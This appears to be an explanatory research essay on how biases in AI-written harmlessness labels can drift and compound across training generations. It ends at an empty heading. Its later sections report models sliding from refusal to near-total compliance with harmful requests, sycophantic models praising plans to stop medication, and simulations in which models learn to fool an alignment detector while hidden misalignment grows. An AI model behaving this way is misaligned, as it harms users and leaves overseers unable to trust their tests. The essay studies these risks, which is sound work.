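# Measuring slow drift in AI-generated harmlessness and ethics labels across training generations

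## How AI-made harmlessness labels pass from one model to the next

A large language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on judgments about its answers, such as which of two replies is better or whether a reply is harmful. For some years paid crowdworkers supplied these judgments, typically tens of thousands for one model, but language models now write many of them. A model that scores or classifies text, for example as harmful or harmless, is a *judge*. If developers use its verdicts to train another model, it is also a *labeler*.

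A model trained on a labeler's verdicts may become the next labeler. Each such cycle is a *round*, or training generation. A *release*, the version that users get, may include many rounds as well as other changes. Suppose a labeler is slightly inclined to call medical questions dangerous. The next model learns this tendency and labels accordingly, so the labels shift. This is *drift*, a change that nobody chose in the labels or values expressed on the same material.

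### One round of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. The only human guidance about harm was two lists of 16 short principles, one for each stage of training, and a few worked examples. The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method that starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily answer harmful requests. This model received 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers; people had written 42,496 of them and a model the rest. It answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Fine-tuning a pretrained model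 on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, produced a less harmful assistant.

The milder assistant then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model, the labeler, received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the probabilities that the labeler assigned to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one, so that 0.45 and 0.15 would become a label of 0.75 in favor of A. This gave one harmlessness comparison per prompt.

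The 182,831 AI comparisons went into a pool with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the pool trained a *preference model*, a network that gives any answer a single score. In the standard formulation, training adjusts the scores until the difference between them reproduces the label:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Last, the assistant went through reinforcement learning. It wrote answers, the preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The labeler isn't used in this step, so its labels affect the assistant only through the preference model's scores.

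The formula also shows how a consistent bias in the labels can pass to the preference model. If the labeler's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to A over B) are always slightly too high, by δ, for the more cautious answer, the preference model can fit those labels perfectly by adding δ to the score of every cautious answer. Random mistakes mostly cancel over 182,831 comparisons, but collecting more comparisons does not remove this bias and only makes the estimate of δ more precise.

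Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce more of whatever scores well. Assistants that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became overly harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage preachy answers seemed to help. When the labeler reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and the assistants learned more extreme responses until the researchers limited every label to between 40 and 60 percent. This limit weakens each label but doesn't correct labels that favor the wrong response.

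This was a single round. The labeler was a pretrained model, or the helpful-only model in the variant with written reasoning, and had not gone through the harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues already envisioned updating the preference model continually with new AI feedback as the assistant changed, and they noted that AI feedback would let them fully automate the process. Later experiments used trained models to label data for further training, to see whether small biases grow.

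### How the 2022 labels compared with human ones

The researchers tested how well their models could label answers, using 438 pairs that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. Of these, 221 came from earlier work and had become too easy, with models picking the better answer well over 90 percent of the time. The 217 new pairs mostly covered subtler questions of harm, including cases where a frank, harmless answer should rank above a polite evasion. When the largest models reasoned step by step, their accuracy on the full set was close to that of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

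A second test used 254 conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant, half harmful and half ethical. It included a conversation only if the crowdworker who held it and an independent reviewer had both rated it at the same end of the harmfulness scale. This makes the labels clean but excludes every borderline conversation, where a slight bias would presumably show first.

Both tests measured accuracy, which counts calling a harmless answer harmful and calling a harmful answer harmless as the same mistake. A judge's *disagreement rate*, the share of items on which it and people give different labels, could therefore stay the same while all its errors shifted in the same direction. Detecting this shift requires the *signed gap*, which is the judge's average score minus the human average, keeping the sign.

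Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants, choosing between two models' replies at each turn of a live conversation. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness to compute Elo ratings, as used in chess, for 24 snapshots of models in training. Assistants trained on AI labels were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. This is good evidence that the method worked in 2022, but only indirect evidence about the labels, because a preference model and a long stretch of reinforcement learning came between the labels and the behavior that the crowdworkers saw.

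### What laboratories do now

According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, its model Claude uses the current constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. The constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution*, is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, though the company concedes that Claude's behavior might not always reflect it. Other developers have borrowed the approach. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative that it describes as aligned with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

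OpenAI has published more about judges than about labelers. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to measure compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, received the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric. It scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The grader therefore gave its own model the top score. That ranking may be correct, and a two-point gap on 596 prompts could easily be noise, but model judges are known to favor their own outputs, as Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023.

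OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared a model's rankings with the public's. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on contentious subjects, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, but less often on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience. In one branch of the project, a model then proposed amendments to the Spec, and the ranking model tested which of them improved agreement with the public. OpenAI warned that the outcome could depend on which model did the ranking. A ranking model's bias can therefore affect the rules as well as the labels.

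It is hard to establish from outside how far any of this goes in the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes training for helpfulness and harmlessness as based mainly on human feedback, and notes that it is not publicly known how much developers use AI to help people evaluate difficult answers. The quality of AI judges is also unsettled. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, and Schwinn and colleagues (2026), who found that judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unusual material that adversarial testing produces.

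### Why nobody can look up the right answer

A labeler that grades arithmetic can also be biased, but anyone can detect the bias by doing the calculations. If it accepts 418 as the product of 17 and 24, multiplying the numbers shows that the answer is 408, even if every model and crowdworker prefers 418. One can check code labels by running the program against its tests, which may be poor but do not depend on the labeler's opinion.

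Harmlessness labels can't be checked the way mathematical answers can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts mathematics, which has objective success criteria, with the large share of model behavior for which there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, an answer that simply helps with the plan complies, and one that begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically is a violation. But one of Anthropic's 2022 principles was to choose the response with more "ethical and moral awareness", provided it did not sound too condescending. A labeler following that principle could reasonably choose the answer that OpenAI counts as a violation, and no calculation would show that either label is wrong.

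Some parts of a harm judgment are questions of fact, such as whether a recipe for a poison would work, but whether it was harmful to give the recipe to someone who could have found it in a library is a different kind of question.

When a model judge and a person disagree, that alone does not show who erred. Guo and Wolfe faced this problem while building their test. Where a rubric's verdict differed from the human label, they reviewed the case by hand to see whether the mistake lay in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label, so another human judgment settled the disagreement.

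Treating the human label as correct is a defensible convention, since harm is harm to people, and a lot of measurement relies on it. But the convention doesn't specify which people should do the labeling or what instructions they should follow. The written policy cannot fully replace their judgment either. OpenAI concluded of its own ranking model that an unbiased determination of what the Spec requires "isn't feasible", because the Spec leaves too much open. Dropping the outside reference altogether is worse. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) survey 373 studies and observe that models evaluating models can add uncertainty when no human or task-based check anchors them.

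We can still measure how far the judge has moved without knowing whether the judge or the human labelers were right at the start. If the items, their human labels and the judge's instructions all stay fixed, and the signed gap between the judge's labels and the human labels grows from two points to five, then the judge has moved by three points.

### Four things that can move a label

In practice they rarely all stay fixed. Imagine that a judge marked 30 percent of answers harmful in January and its successor marks 34 percent in June. The labeler has changed, but so perhaps have the answers, because the assistant that writes them has gone through more training. The written policy may have changed too. With the January judge's results, the January answers and the January policy all on file, one can swap in the June versions one at a time. The figures here are invented:

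| Judge | Answers | Policy | Marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 30% |
| June | January | January | 31% |
| June | June | January | 36% |
| June | June | June | 34% |

The new judge adds one point, the new answers add five, and the new policy subtracts two, for a net change of four. Only the one point from the new judge could be judge drift, so the raw comparison would have overstated it fourfold. The split can depend on the order of the swaps, since two judges may agree on January's answers and differ on June's. This breakdown can't be done without the archive.

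The fourth thing that can change is the human standard, which matters whenever someone compares the judge with people. *Constitutional AI* contains an unplanned example. In earlier work, the same group had asked crowdworkers only which response was more harmless, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the 2022 comparisons, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. They also hired the new raters through Surge AI, having mostly used Upwork and Mechanical Turk before. The difference in harmlessness ratings between the helpful-only assistant and the one trained on human harm labels was much smaller than in the earlier study. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, which seems likely, but the workforce changed at the same time, so the data cannot separate the two effects. At least part of the change came from how people rated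 the models, so anyone who treated the ratings as a measure of the models alone would have mistaken it for a change in the models' values.

Researchers can save a judge model and run it again later. They can also keep the labels that a human panel gave in 2022, but they cannot ask those people again as they were in 2022.

### Changing the rules on purpose

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI publicly revised its written policy with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganized the rules under five values. They ask the model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also adjusted some behavioral defaults and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*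 (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the overall philosophy similar. But users can now override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could override. The sections on loving humanity and being curious were also removed, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

A judge that applies the new Spec may well score some old answers differently, such as those whose main merit was curiosity. That difference is not drift, because OpenAI dated and published the change, and critics could compare the versions within days. OpenAI had given this as a reason for publishing rules, saying that they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

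The simplest precaution is to score the same answers under both versions and report the difference separately, because a change between versions can itself shift the scores. Guo and Wolfe write that part of the rise from 72 percent to the high 80s is expected because they tested older models against a Spec that had changed since those models were trained. OpenAI calls the effect small.

Revision and drift cannot be perfectly separated. A judge that reads the Spec as part of its instructions responds to its wording, so even an edit that isn't meant to affect verdicts could shift them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the October revision renamed the model from "the assistant" to "GPT" throughout. Only a test could show whether that affects a judge's verdicts. OpenAI's models also do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a deliberate change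 may reach their behavior months later, mixed with unintended changes.

The third complication seems to me the most serious of them for anyone reading the record afterwards.

When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be sensible in a given case, but it also turns a change that nobody decided on into official policy, and a later comparison of behavior with policy would show no discrepancy.

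Researchers have three main ways to look for the part of a change that nobody chose. They can have each new judge re-score an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels. They can audit the values that successive models express by asking each model the same questions and tracking how the answers change. Or they can recruit a *fresh human panel* to label current material without seeing earlier labels. A fresh panel covers answers that older collections don't contain, but the human standard may also shift from one panel to the next.

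## Do small biases grow when models train on their own judgments?

When a slightly biased labeler trains its successor, the successor could keep the bias unchanged, lose part of it, or add to it. The *per-round bias* is the average shift in one direction that a single round adds. Even a tiny per-round bias adds up to a large shift if it keeps the same sign over enough rounds, but the sign may change.

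Three experiments from 2026 repeatedly trained models on their own output, and the results look contradictory. In one, a model's tendencies shifted in the direction a judge's choices favored. In another, most traits held steady or faded. In the third, models that had refused most harmful requests ended up complying with nearly all of them. The experiments fed different material back into training, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

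### A judge that picks the training data

The easiest loop to analyze has a judge that selects answers. In a five-week project, a researcher built such a loop around two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to have a tendency either to take risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the researcher measured the tendency again on separate prompts.

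Both tendencies had scores between 0 and 1. The gambling score was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For the coding score, the model answered three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and a frozen copy of the original model rated how insecure the answers were.

Two measurements on the six candidates turned out to forecast most of what followed. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, so it is zero if all six are equally risky. *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. It is 1 if the judge's preference rises in step with risk, 0 if its preferences have nothing to do with risk, and −1 if it consistently prefers safety. The kept answers should differ from the average candidate by

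expected shift = spread × agreement

and training should then bring the model to the average of the kept answers. With a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.10, the expected shift is 0.03. A model that took the risky gamble 40 percent of the time would take it about 43 percent of the time after one round.

An agreement of 0.10 means that risk accounts for only 1 percent (0.10 squared) of the variation in the judge's preferences. Someone reading individual verdicts would hardly notice an effect that small, but it still moves the model by three points.

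The rule comes from animal breeding, where the breeder's equation relates the traits of the animals a farmer keeps to those of the next generation. Breeders also include a factor for how strict the selection is. It can be left out here because the researcher happened to keep the best two of six answers. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, those two lie on average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the factor is close to one. Keeping only the best answer would raise it to about 1.27, and the same slightly biased judge would move the model a third further per round.

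To test the rule, the researcher first used the average of the kept answers to predict the next measured value. Across 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80 percent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set (R² = 0.80). Some of that fit is built into the calculation, because the agreement comes from the same judge scores that decide which answers are kept. In a harder test, the researcher used only first-round measurements to forecast where the whole run would end. This forecast was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Its average error rose only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

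So a judge's preferences do steer a model that trains on its choices. But the typical run moved by more than two fifths of the scale, which is much larger than a slow drift. The experiment could not have confirmed a shift of 0.03 in any single round, because the rule's one-round error was 0.081.

### Why the movement slows or changes direction

Selection moved most runs in the first few rounds, and then they leveled off, partly because the spread shrank. If a share *p* of answers takes the risky option, the spread is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 when half the answers are risky, 0.30 at 90 percent and 0.10 at 99 percent. With a constant agreement of 0.10, the shift per round would fall from five points to three and then to one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when models retrain on selected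 outputs, the average reward rises while its variance collapses.

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. Agreement depends on the answers the judge is choosing between, and training keeps changing those. A harmlessness judge might prefer the more cautious answer while most candidates are reckless, then start to mark caution down once every candidate contains a lecture. Its agreement with caution would turn from positive to negative even though the judge hadn't changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, changes in agreement were enough to make some runs drift up and others drift down. Anyone who measures a labeler's bias once and multiplies it by the number of planned rounds risks the same error.

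A judge can also pick answers with a certain trait often, even if it doesn't favor the trait itself. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a trait can spread just because it tends to occur in better answers, and that it does not spread when the trait and quality are unrelated.

The researcher deliberately changed each quantity once. In one trial, the six candidates had become nearly identical and the tendency had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the tendency moved again. In the other, replacing the judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answer reversed a run that had climbed near the top of the scale. One trial of each change is weak evidence, though both results fit the rule linking these quantities to movement in the tendency.

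### Models that copy their predecessors

Models also learn from earlier models' text without a judge choosing among answers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow in that case. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers gave each starting model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone, then trained each new model on text from the one before it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100.

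In the main tests with chat answers and free-form documents, every round restarted from the original model, so only the text carried the trait forward. The trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew in 12 of 270 document trials, about 4 percent. In chat training, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it dropped to near zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits more stable but not stronger, and the mystical tone persisted for 20 rounds without growing.

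Growth was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues reran several chat settings in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the same starting model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs (25.3 percent), ranging from 0 of 20 for optimism to 20 of 30 for hopelessness. When they also retrained the starting model, the trait grew in 1 of 170 runs (0.6 percent). This low rate is weak evidence that growth is rare, because the retrained starting model often never acquired the trait.

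#### Continuing or starting over

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model. The preferred answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The mystical tone and superstitious optimism grew most, misanthropy grew moderately, and a general tendency to give bad advice barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, traits grew little. The one exception was a large dataset with a constant learning rate, where growth stopped after the second round.

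The model from which each training round starts affects whether a bias grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the newest model scores 10 points higher on a trait than the original, and one round of training moves a model in the preferred direction by half the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If each round restarts from the original, the next model scores 5 points above the original, and the one after that, which learns from a weaker example, scores 2.5 points above. If each round continues from the previous model, the score goes from 10 points above the original to 15, and then to 22.5 because the gap has widened.

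When Roe and colleagues trained one model on its own documents round after round, without restarting, the trait did not grow significantly, so continued training was not enough by itself. Documents only give the model examples to imitate, while preference pairs also push it away from the rejected answers. The trait grew even when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, provided that model showed less of the trait.

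The newer answer was automatically marked as preferred in every pair, without a judge reading them, to represent users who always like the latest model better. A labeler with mixed preferences would presumably produce a weaker push, and the rule of spread times agreement gives some idea of how much weaker.

#### What a 15-point threshold leaves out

Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if it scored at least 15 points above the starting model in the fourth round or later. They chose this threshold to avoid mistaking noise in GPT-4o-mini's scores for growth, which is reasonable for finding runaway growth. But a trait that rose by two points every round would gain only 12 points in six rounds, so the run would count as having no growth. We therefore can't conclude much about slow drift from their finding that growth is rare.

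Longer runs give a tighter limit. Over 20 rounds, any steady rise of 0.75 points or more per round would reach the threshold, noise aside. But this covers only one trait on one small model. If a labeler's standard for calling something harmful moved by half a point per round, a test like this could still miss it.

When traits grew strongly in chat and document training, the models' answers usually became incoherent. Some models filled their replies with lucky emojis, and others repeated the same apology. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, since developers would notice a broken model. The safeguard is weaker in preference training, where coherence scores mostly stayed high even though sentences became much shorter. The researchers call this the most concerning setting they tested, because a model could become noticeably more biased while still appearing to work. Models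 that became sycophantic in chat training also stayed fluent on the surface while praising people's plans to stop taking medication.

### A model that serves as its own teacher

The largest changes came from an experiment that used no judge and no preference pairs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The model receives extra text with the prompt only when it acts as the teacher, and training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's. Developers use this method to make a model absorb feedback or instructions permanently. In this experiment the extra text was harmless, and adding it to a prompt did not make the original models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

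After every update, however, the student became the next teacher. Any small change in its predictions therefore affected the target for the following step.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3, two open model families, on 20 harmful prompts that both models initially refused or answered safely. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and a separate judge model classified each reply as refusal or compliance. In the strongest setting, the models trained on answers written by the teacher (the *off-policy* variant), and compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3. When the student wrote the answers, compliance reached at most 73 percent. In a more realistic variant, a friendly simulated user who accepted refusals supplied the extra text, and Qwen3's compliance still rose to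 as much as 64 percent.

These figures come from the worst point in each run. After each pass through the prompts, the researchers tested the model and discarded that version if more than 5 percent of its answers were broken. They then used held-out questions to choose which remaining version to report, taking the one with the highest combined score on two safety tests. Combining the scores avoided picking a different version for each test, but taking the highest means the results show how far the models can shift more than how they behave in a typical run. This choice can hardly explain a rise of more than 60 points, though it would matter a great deal for a rise of three.

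Each step was small. The Phi-4 version behind the 94 percent figure had gone through the 20 prompts four times, and the Qwen3 version six times. The teacher changed after every prompt, so there were 80 replacements for Phi-4 and 120 for Qwen3. The average rise per replacement was about 0.85 points for Phi-4 and 0.55 for Qwen3, or between two and four of the 440 requests. Two runs of the test would differ by that much by chance, so someone who compared each model only with the one before it would probably have found nothing wrong.

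Two controls suggest that the repetition caused the rise in compliance. Compliance did not rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout, or when the researchers only fine-tuned the models on the 20 safe answers. Keeping the original teacher, like the restarts that Roe and colleagues used, stops each round from building on the last. The extra text also mattered, because a control text that discouraged compliance lowered it or left it roughly level.

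The researchers suggest that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. Recursion would then enlarge the change. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the trained models differed from the originals mostly in those first words. They present it as a hypothesis and leave open why some harmless texts have this effect.

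Compliance is a rather crude measure of harm. StrongREJECT, the other safety test, measures how harmful a reply is, and some of the increases were much smaller on that test. Training on specially selected harmless prompts raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 83 percent for Qwen3 and 70 percent for Phi-4, but their StrongREJECT scores reached only 24 and 21 percent. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in early tests. The judge for StrongREJECT was Qwen3 14B, the original version of one of the tested models.

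Two further results suggest that drift could go unnoticed. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on following formatting instructions did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the change. The effect also grew with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to extra text.

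### Which experiment resembles a labeling loop

| Experiment | What went back into training | What set the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by a judge | Two of six answers per prompt | The judge's preferences | The tendency followed the judge |
| Roe and colleagues, chats and documents | Raw outputs | Nothing beyond the text itself | Mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, preference pairs | Newest answers over the original model's | The newest answer always won | Growth if training continued, little after restarts |
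| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The model's own predictions with extra text | The effect of the extra text | Large rise in compliance |

Selection by a judge is the closest match to a labeling loop, because verdicts go back into training. It shows most directly how a labeler's slight preference could shift the next model. The preference pairs are the second closest match, since they have the same form as the comparisons in Constitutional AI, but the outcome of every comparison was decided in advance. Raw outputs and self-distillation contain no verdicts, although a lab may well use both methods on a model that later serves as a labeler.

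Even the selection experiment is much simpler than Constitutional AI. Its model imitated whole answers that the judge had kept, whereas Constitutional AI used the labels to train a preference model, which then guided the assistant's reinforcement learning. The researcher lists reinforcement learning and constitutional feedback as future work.

A larger gap is that all three experiments measured only what the trained models wrote, not how those models would label other models' answers. A model that has become more cautious in its own replies may also start to mark other replies as harmful for lacking caution, but this is an assumption, and a full labeling loop depends on it. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the untested case in which developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, which may strengthen its blind spots from round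 to round.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar loop mathematically. In its model, users pick one of several outputs, the next generator trains on their picks, and the users' tastes move toward that generator's outputs. A labeler that learns from the outputs it has helped select would behave similarly.

If preferences stay fixed and users choose from very many outputs, each round multiplies the odds of one kind of output over another by a constant. Suppose half the answers are cautious at the start, and each round multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by 1.1. After 10 rounds the odds are about 2.6 to 1, so 72 percent of the answers are cautious. After 50 rounds the odds are about 117 to 1, and more than 99 percent are cautious.

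When tastes change as well, the system can reach several end points, depending on where it starts. Wei and colleagues' theorem for this case proves that an output will eventually dominate if it already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. An output with a smaller lead might also come to dominate, but the theorem doesn't prove the broader claim in their introduction that even a slightly preferred item eventually does.

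The result changes if every round also includes enough data from a fixed source. The system then settles at the same end point wherever it began. That point can still reflect the judge's preferences, but chance events in early rounds no longer decide the outcome. In a labeling loop, this would mean adding the same human labels to the training data each round. This differs from using human labels as an anchor set to score each new judge. Wei and colleagues confirmed their results with image generators and with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so it is unknown how much human data a modern labeler would need.

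Starting each generation from a freshly pretrained model should help, because a bias can then carry over only through the data. But if the previous model's labels lean toward caution, the new model still learns from them.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines a much broader claim, called the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers specified) will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment using "fixed and unreliable metrics".

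The argument begins with an analogy to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random molecular motion will cool it unless a burner supplies energy. An aligned system is also in an unusual state, so random changes would tend to make it less aligned. Developers can counter this by selecting the systems that look aligned, but that may eventually stop working. When developers train a model for too long against a fixed reward model, it learns to score well without giving better answers. Clymer and colleagues expect drift to similarly produce systems that exploit weaknesses in a fixed alignment test.

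They also raise the main objection themselves. A misaligned system that passes every test is in an unusual state too, so why should random changes lead from alignment to hidden misalignment and not the other way? The hypothesis needs some asymmetry between the two, and one candidate is the *counting argument*, which makes three claims:

1. Far more possible settings of a model's parameters produce hidden misalignment than produce alignment, among models that perform equally well in training.
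2. Small steps can lead from the aligned settings to the misaligned ones without making performance worse along the way.
3. After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

If any of these is false, this version of the argument fails. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of them. They doubt the first, because current models don't seem to become secretly misaligned when nobody selects against it. They think the second could also be false, if a model can't learn to fool a detector without damaging abilities it needs for other tasks.

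Even if drift happens, it could be slow. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Some were detectable once misaligned, and the simulation replaced those with aligned agents that took their drift rate and detectability from the surviving population. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The decline slowed because removal weeded out the fastest-drifting agents. But the result depended heavily on the starting population. When few agents drifted slowly to begin with, undetectable misalignment had time to build up first.

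The other simulation shows how a test can become less useful. It represented a model with four numbers, including its true alignment and the amount by which a detector overstated it. Training rewarded high detector readings and occasionally lowered true alignment slightly. The overstatement grew until the detector rated a model as fully aligned when it was less than half aligned. Random errors in the detector were enough to make the overstatement grow, because training suppressed false alarms. When the simulation also penalized fooling the detector, alignment no longer dropped to zero.

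The post's experiments provide only weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary instruction-following data and measured how often they chose illegal, power-seeking actions in email scenarios. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, but its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis is wrong or won't be a problem in practice.

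Readers of the post raised other doubts. One argued that breaking a model's fine-tuning would mostly return it to the behavior of the underlying pretrained model, which would be erratic but have no coherent bad goals. The same reader objected to calling it drift when developers reward task completion and get a model that pursues little else. Another thought that misalignment depends more on a model's capability than on how long developers fine-tune it.

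The 2026 experiments add evidence on both sides. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a safe model unsafe through many small modifications, as the hypothesis predicts, but their training never selected for safety, so they tested only the weaker half of the hypothesis. Roe and colleagues saw traits fade, which seems reassuring because most of those traits were undesirable, but they did not test a desirable one. Harmlessness is also a trait that developers add to a pretrained model, so if copying tends to wear away added traits, it could wear away harmlessness too.

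The hypothesis's point about fixed tests also applies to slow drift in harm labels, which can happen without hidden goals or anything else so dramatic. An anchor set is a fixed, imperfect test, and it stays informative about labelers only while developers neither train on it nor repeatedly choose labelers by their scores on it.

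## How many labels it takes to see a small bias repeated every round

Catching a small repeated bias in time depends mostly on how many items are re-scored and which earlier judge the current one is compared with. The biases and flip rates below are illustrative, because the 2026 experiments with training loops did not measure how the models labeled. A *point* is one percentage point in the share of items that a judge marks harmful.

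### How the bias adds up

Let b(t) be the bias after round t, starting from zero. Suppose each round passes on a fraction r of the existing bias and adds a per-round bias d:

b(t) = r × b(t − 1) + d

With r = 1, the new labeler inherits the whole bias. Restarting from the original model or mixing in fixed human labels should push r below 1, while the continued preference training that Roe and colleagues tested behaved as if r were above 1. With d = 0.5 points, the bias grows like this:

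| Round | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 13.0 |

At r = 0.8 the bias levels off at d / (1 − r) = 2.5 points, where each round adds as much new bias as it removes old bias. At r = 1.2 it would pass 90 points in twenty rounds. A judge that already marks 30 percent of answers harmful can't drift that far, so the formula only describes the early rounds of a growing bias. The columns are identical in round one, so a single measurement can't show which one a loop will follow.

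The total also depends on whether d keeps its sign. If every round moved the labels by half a point in a random direction and r were 1, the typical distance from the start after ten rounds would be 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6 points instead of 5. Some evidence suggests that judges change direction between releases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient in one new version, then 133 points harsher in the next. But each release combines many changes, so this is weak evidence about successive rounds of one labeling loop.

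### Two judges, one set of items

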